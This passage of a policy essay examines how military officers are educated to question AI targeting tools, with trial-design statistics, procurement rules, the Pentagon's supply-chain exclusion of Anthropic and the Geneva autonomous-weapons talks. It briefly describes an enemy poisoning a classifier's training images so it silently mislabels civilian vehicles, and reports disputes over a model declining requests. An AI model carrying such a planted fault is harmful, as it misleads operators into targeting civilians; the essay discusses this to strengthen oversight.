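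Grades alone don't provide this evidence. *A New Form of Accountability in JPME* (Mulready-Stone, 2024) shows this with an example from the Naval War College. A department there listed what its course should teach and compared the list with its assignments. The research paper, on which students spent most of the term, matched nothing on the list. A student could earn a high mark on it without learning anything the department wanted officers to learn. An AI course could easily have the same fault if, for example, its stated aim was to teach students to question an AI agent but it graded the agents they built.

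GAO's *Nuclear Enterprise* (2025) suggests what an audit of AI teaching might find. GAO asked all 23 joint programmes at staff and war college level about nuclear deterrence, and every one reported teaching it. Of their 179 core courses, 71 had some content on the subject, but only 23 courses had a learning outcome or objective that mentioned it directly. One of these was "Understand nuclear deterrence", which is too vague to assess. The example from the Army's staff college was a question about what had driven the development of deterrence strategy. A similar survey on AI would be worth running, but a college could report full coverage of AI with outcomes just as vague.

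Certification under the new system takes six years. A college passes seven milestones and must report four years of data on its students. By June 2025, about a third of the programmes had reached conditional certification, the halfway point. GAO reports that officials in different services gave it different completion dates, from 2027 to 2029, and that the Joint Chiefs set time frames only in February 2026.

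Mulready-Stone defends the four years, because improvements in teaching rarely show up in the data in less than three. She worries more about impatient generals, who often stay only two or three years, and about colleges that collect results and never use them, as some civilian universities have done. For AI, though, four years is longer than most software versions last. A college could collect four years of data on a lasting skill, such as comparing a system's trials with today's mission, and test skill with a particular tool whenever it changes.

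The examinations that Hegseth has ordered for the colleges will count towards class standing, which only compares students with one another. A student could rank first even if the whole class accepted a third of the wrong AI recommendations it received. Colleges will need to publish scores against a fixed standard as well as a ranking.

The Joint Warfighter Evaluation, the new test for colonels and Navy captains, could provide large-scale evidence about officers' behaviour. The Pentagon plans to study the first results, from February to June 2027, before deciding how to develop the test. But there are six versions, and Military Times reports that the Navy's is in person while the Marine Corps' is an eight-hour remote assessment. The scores therefore can't be used to compare how well the services educate their officers. A higher average among colonels who chose an AI course also wouldn't prove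 that the course helped, since they may have been better at the task to begin with.

### A trial of one course

Random assignment solves that problem. Suppose a staff college wants to know whether its new course on questioning AI works. It draws lots to decide which officers take the course, then puts both groups through an exercise with an AI adviser whose advice includes planted mistakes.

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests a starting point, because its model predicted that cadets would accept 8.3 percent of wrong recommendations. Say the course aims to halve that to 4.15 percent. The number of wrong recommendations each group has to face is

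n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate of mistakes without the course and p₂ the rate with it. The value of a is 1.96, which limits the chance of seeing an effect that doesn't exist to 5 percent. The value of b is 0.84, which gives the trial an 80 percent chance (its "power") of detecting the effect if it is real. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0761 + 0.0398) / 0.0415² ≈ 530

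With 530 decisions in each group, the college would expect about 44 mistakes without the course and 22 with it.

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, which would require 530 officers per group making one decision each. It is cheaper to have each officer make several, but a careless officer tends to be careless repeatedly, so five decisions by one person tell the college less than one decision each by five people. The correction is to multiply n by

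D = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of decisions per officer and r is the correlation between them. With five decisions and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1.8. The college then needs about 950 decisions, or 190 officers in each group. Asking more of each officer saves less than one might expect. With 20 wrong recommendations each instead of five, the college would still need about 127 officers per group.

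Officers in one seminar share an instructor and talk over lunch, so students who take the course may pass it on to those who don't. The college can avoid this by assigning whole seminars to one group or the other, but classmates then resemble each other, and the correction grows to

D = 1 + (m − 1)r + m(k − 1)s

where k is the number of officers in a seminar and s is the correlation between decisions by different officers in the same seminar. With 16 officers and s at only 0.02, D rises to 3.3, and each group needs about 350 officers, or 22 seminars. If s is 0.05, each group needs 37. The Army's staff college has some 60 to 75 seminars a year, so it could run the first trial comfortably and the second only by using nearly the whole class. The Army War College, with 384 resident students, would have to combine two years for even the first.

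These numbers depend heavily on the 8.3 percent, which is uncertain. The West Point study's confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. A trial that assigned individuals would need about 370 officers per group at the lower rate and about 125 at the higher one. Majors may also behave differently from cadets. A college should run a small pilot to estimate the rate and both correlations, but it shouldn't judge the course by the pilot. With 16 officers per group, a course that halves mistakes would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in eight.

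The exercise must include correct recommendations, or a course that taught blanket refusal would get a perfect score. Suppose the adviser is right 80 percent of the time, so each officer sees 20 correct recommendations and the five wrong ones, and untrained officers reject 10 percent of the correct ones. If the course has no effect on this rate, a trial with 190 individually assigned officers per group has about an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase of four percentage points or more. The college should set that limit before the trial. Otherwise it may find no significant increase and report that there was none, when the trial was too small to detect one.

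As at West Point, officers should record their own answer before they see the advice. The college can then distinguish officers who resisted a bad recommendation from those who never saw one that contradicted their answer.

The main test should use the time limits that officers will face in their posts, and the college can add an untimed version to help diagnose poor results. Officers who do well only when untimed know what to check but haven't made it a habit, so they need more practice rather than another lecture. The college can compare the groups' scores under each condition. However, showing reliably that time pressure changes the course's effect would require roughly four times as many decisions as detecting the effect itself, if the change were as large as the effect.

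Six months later, the college should repeat the test with new cases and no warning. If half the seminars take the course in the autumn and the rest take it in the spring after the retest, everyone still gets the course. Retesting officers in their units is harder. Only 45 percent of the invited West Point cadets finished their survey. At that rate, a college would need to start with about 425 officers per group to get 190 responses, and those who replied might be the ones who remembered the most. Ordering officers to take the test would work better than inviting them.

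Even a good result would not prove that units make fewer mistakes, because one major is only part of a staff. Real wrongful strikes are too rare to measure the course's effect, but the force could plant out-of-date targets in exercises and compare how units with several graduates and units with none handle them. Ideally, it would first assign the graduates to units at random.

### Signs of a programme that exists only on paper

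Most AI courses will never get a trial of this size. An inspector can still look for a few warning signs.

A course's completion rate doesn't measure how much officers learn. Brushwood (2026), in *Driving PME Transformation for the Total Force*, describes the Army staff college's redesigned distance course, which is two thirds shorter, at 12 months, but keeps every learning objective. The college expects the change to raise completion rates and to improve readiness by producing more qualified officers each year. The article appeared before the course launched, so there were no results to report. A shorter course may well be better, particularly for reservists with civilian jobs, but more officers will hold the qualification whether or not they learn as much as before. The college could check how much they learn by giving graduates of the new course the old examination.

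Another warning sign is that nobody fails. If 5 percent of officers fell short of the standard, fewer than 1 in 100 classes of 100 officers would have no failures, so a perfect record probably means the test is too easy or the standard isn't enforced. The inspector can also give the test to officers who haven't taken the course. If most of them pass, passing is weak evidence that the teaching works.

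Programmes can fail too, and may be treated with the same leniency. GAO found that 77 of 336 seminars at the Army and Air Force staff colleges in 2016–18 had no student from the naval services, although the rules for joint education required one. The students received their joint credit anyway. Joint Staff officials had a fair reason for allowing this, since a college can't control whom the Navy sends. But an AI education requirement would also do little if programmes could miss it for three years without consequences.

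An inspector should also compare the date of each officer's last test with the date of the last software update. An officer who passed in 2025 may have learned to spot errors that the current version no longer makes, and may never have seen the new ones. The inspector should treat a missing version number on a certificate as a warning sign.

The last check is whether the course has any connection to officers' jobs. Marine Corps Times reported in 2024 that faculty were willing to revise their teaching to suit the services' needs, but that little had been done to start. A service that takes an AI course seriously should be able to list the posts that require it. An inspector could pick ten officers who approve AI-generated targets and ask which have passed the course, which version they took and when. If the personnel office needs a month to find out, the service has not been using the course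 to decide who gets those posts.

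## What officers cannot control

Even if every officer who approves AI-generated targets had passed a demanding test on the current software, they would still depend on other people's decisions. Programme managers choose the system, ministers set the pace of adoption, suppliers build the model and write its terms of use, and legislators and diplomats write the law. People who favour professional self-government, in which officers set and enforce their own standards, have an answer to each of these limits.

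### Choices made before delivery

Developers decide what data a targeting system learns from and what its screen shows before an officer first logs in. Officer training can help the user notice a bad design decision but not reverse it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives an example from Maven, whose image-recognition software had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and was little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

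Other faults are much harder to notice. An enemy could tamper with the images used to train a classifier so that it consistently labels some civilian vehicles as military. The software would work as trained and give no warning. An officer could discover the fault only by comparing the classifier's labels with another source.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute held a briefing on this problem in March 2026. The notice on the United Nations disarmament office's website (UNODA, 2026) describes procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. Some officers are in charge at that stage, but they work in acquisition rather than in the units that will use the system.

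ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. The supplier would also have to provide a "model card" listing gaps in the training data, test conditions, known failures and uses for which the system should not be fielded. Commercial developers already publish such cards voluntarily.

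The cards would help schools as well as buyers, because a staff college can't ask officers to compare a system's trials with today's mission unless they can read about the trials. But ARI does not specify who would run the tests, and a supplier that fills in its own card has an incentive to list few failures. Commercial models also change quickly. The Pentagon wants new ones in service within 30 days of their public release. If certifying a new version took 90 days, officers would use it for two months before the results arrived. Certifying the first version fully and running a shorter test on each update would be more realistic.

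Supporters of self-government can reply that officers should join the development team. The 18th Airborne Corps did this with Maven, and its soldiers prompted improvements to an algorithm after the weather changed. This approach is probably best for displays, alerts and default settings, which users understand better than any certifier. It works less well for a commercial language model, because the developer has usually trained it before any officer sees it. An officer who spends a year helping build a system may also become its champion, so someone else should decide whether it passes.

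### Orders from the top

Ministers can within months change much of what officers rely on, as Hegseth did with the war colleges and the senior military lawyers. His most important orders on AI are in the Department of War's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, in which he directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

Its main theme is speed. Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He made the 30-day target for new models a primary criterion for buying them, and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the main projects deploy AI. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and contracting. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The rule that crews must understand their autonomous weapons is in a Pentagon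 directive, so the board appears able to waive it.

The public text contains very little about training. Each part of the department had 60 days to submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent, and service chiefs and the heads of the major commands had 30 days to name an "AI Integration Lead". The text doesn't require the people who use AI to understand its limits, and it doesn't mention officer schools. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, which could discourage a commander from making a staff practise without AI.

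Future funding for AI systems will depend mainly on how much people use them and on the systems' effect on missions. This could give officers some influence, since a tool they stop using should lose funding. But Hegseth also wants to manage adoption rates as "decisive variables", so commanders may press their staffs to use a tool they have good reason to avoid.

Defenders of the strategy argue that slow adoption is itself dangerous, because an enemy who finds targets faster can strike first. ARI, which wants tighter rules, accepts that AI brings real advantages in speed and where jamming cuts the link to a human controller. It also notes that the push for adoption has lasted through two administrations. The defenders could add that people die when equipment is missing as well as when it is faulty, as the drone attack on the command post in Kuwait showed.

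Whether haste is worth the risk depends on the system. Suppose a month of testing means a system arrives too late to save two lives, but the test is certain to find a fault that would kill 100 people, if the system has one. Testing then saves lives on average if the chance of such a fault is above 2 percent. At a base under daily drone attack, a month's delay could lead to far more than two deaths. For software that picks buildings in a city, the fault could be worse and waiting might do little harm, but Hegseth's rule treats both cases alike.

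Patriot crews' habits followed the official guidance, which weakens the argument some supporters of self-government would make that professional habits outlast ministers. In a democracy, ministers are also entitled to overrule officers on such matters, and sometimes they are right to, as in Posen's account of British air defence. Officers who think an order to field a system is lawful but unwise can put the test results in writing and explain the risks of rushing. If ministers ignore them, it is up to the legislature to decide whether to intervene.

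### The supplier's terms

Developers know much more than officers about what a model learned from and what it will refuse to do, although even they can't fully explain its answers. They can also write limits into a contract. In the January strategy, Hegseth tried to end such limits by requiring "any lawful use" language in all the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that this would conflict with the safety rules many companies apply to all their customers.

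In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March Hegseth excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. An August ruling in Anthropic's favour covered only one of those laws.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
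|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |
| Present effect | A permanent injunction blocks it | The exclusion remains in force |

Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* reports that the California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The D.C. Circuit majority had the same record but found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's public statements about AI safety. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the judges attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term.

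The Pentagon mainly argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence: Anthropic's model, Claude, had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

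On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

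The Pentagon's position is close to the case for professional self-government. An officer answers to the law and to an elected government, while a company answers to its owners and can't see the operation it is restricting, which is a strong argument against letting suppliers decide which missions are acceptable. But an "any lawful use" clause removes an outside check and leaves more to officers' judgement, at a time when the Pentagon has cut the staff who help officers make those judgements.

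The ruling could also make suppliers less candid. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A developer that knows its model is unsafe for some task might hesitate to ask for a contractual limit. ARI's model card would partly solve this by warning officers about unsuitable uses without giving the company a veto.

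Officers have to work with the result, whichever side wins. The Pentagon set 30 September as its deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic, less than seven months after the designation. A staff that had learned how Claude fails would have to learn how its replacement fails, on a schedule that nobody in the headquarters chose. Commanders can prepare by finding out before an operation which requests a model refuses, and by practising without the model.

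### Norms, orders, statutes and treaties

If a company should not have the last word on how the military uses AI, the alternative is public rules. These rules differ in who can change them and what happens to people who break them.

| Type of rule | Who can change it | What it can do to someone who breaks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | The profession, over years | Cost them respect and perhaps promotion | It can't stop a superior who doesn't share it |
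| Order or directive | A commander or minister, within a day | Lead to discipline or a court-martial | Whoever issued it can withdraw it |
| Statute | The legislature, usually over months or years | Lead to prosecution, a court order or a loss of funds | Someone has to enforce it, and courts often defer on security |
| Treaty | The states that joined, over years | Bring pressure from other states, or prosecution under national law | It doesn't bind states that stay out |

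The difference between a directive and a statute matters in practice because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only the directive. But passing a statute does not ensure that it is followed. Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law, and the Pentagon still moved to close it. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but treated this as a harmless error.

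Congress usually directs the armed forces through the annual defence authorisation act. Congress is better at making the Pentagon produce a document or reorganise an office than at making officers competent. The 2020 act led to an AI education strategy, but not a defined AI workforce. Section 1802 of the 2026 act replaced the executives who oversaw separate programmes with executives who manage whole portfolios, as Holland & Knight explain. That provision concerns who buys systems, not what their users must understand.

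ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, so that officers have time to think. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defences that must respond faster would be exempt. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of a situation and benefit little from more than about seven.

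Some of that research tested drivers in simulated automated cars, whose task is simpler than deciding whether a radar track is an airliner. ARI itself argues that Patriot crews with less than ten seconds could not exercise real control, so five seconds is hard to defend as enough. The exemption would probably also cover Patriot, ARI's main example. The proposal makes more sense for weapons that attack targets on the ground, where it would force someone to justify leaving people out of the decision. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training, a clear display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

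### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

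Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members (about 55 percent). But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The expert group preparing the text, the GGE on LAWS, included training in its draft of 18 December 2025. Under this *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" train operators and those in the chain of command, teach them what the weapon can and can't do in the circumstances they expect, and take measures against automation bias. States "must" have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. If the draft became binding as written, a state would therefore be required to have these investigations but could train nobody without breaking a rule.

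The wording became softer in 2026. On 3 September, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates that one paragraph had changed because understanding is "difficult to ensure", so states would instead ensure that "it can be understood". A state could probably satisfy the new wording with a clear manual that no officer had read. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text, agreed two days later, still affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the properties officers most need to ask about.

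Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law is enough. Türkiye's delegation said that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines. These governments are making the case for self-government at the international level, and they are partly right. The law of war already covers every weapon, and Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, agrees that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force. But Hinds also thinks that letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. National guidelines would let each government decide whether and where to draw that line.

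Even a strong treaty might not cover the systems officers use most. The December draft covers only autonomous weapons. A decision-support system such as Maven falls outside it if a person approves each strike, so the treaty would not have applied to the strike on the school at Minab.

### A refusal with the law behind it

The major with 12 minutes to decide could cite only a general duty to take feasible precautions. A colonel could reply that no further check was feasible, and the major would then risk a court-martial over a matter of opinion. A more specific law would make refusing safer. Congress might require someone to examine an image less than 30 days old before any strike on a building that software has proposed as a target, unless the commander signs a statement explaining why this is impossible. The major could then cite the missing check, which the colonel could waive only by signing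 that statement.

Such a rule would have applied at Minab, where a recent image would have shown the school's football pitch. It would also have been feasible, since examining 1,000 images for five minutes each takes about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 11 analysts. The exception would cover cases such as a bomb on its way to a market, where waiting for a picture could get people killed.

The law would still depend on the people applying it. Legislators can require an image and a signature, but they can't foresee every kind of building or every trick an enemy might use. An analyst who opens the image and clicks "confirmed" two seconds later has technically complied. Whether the analyst checks for details such as a football pitch depends on training and on whether the commander ever asks what was in the image.
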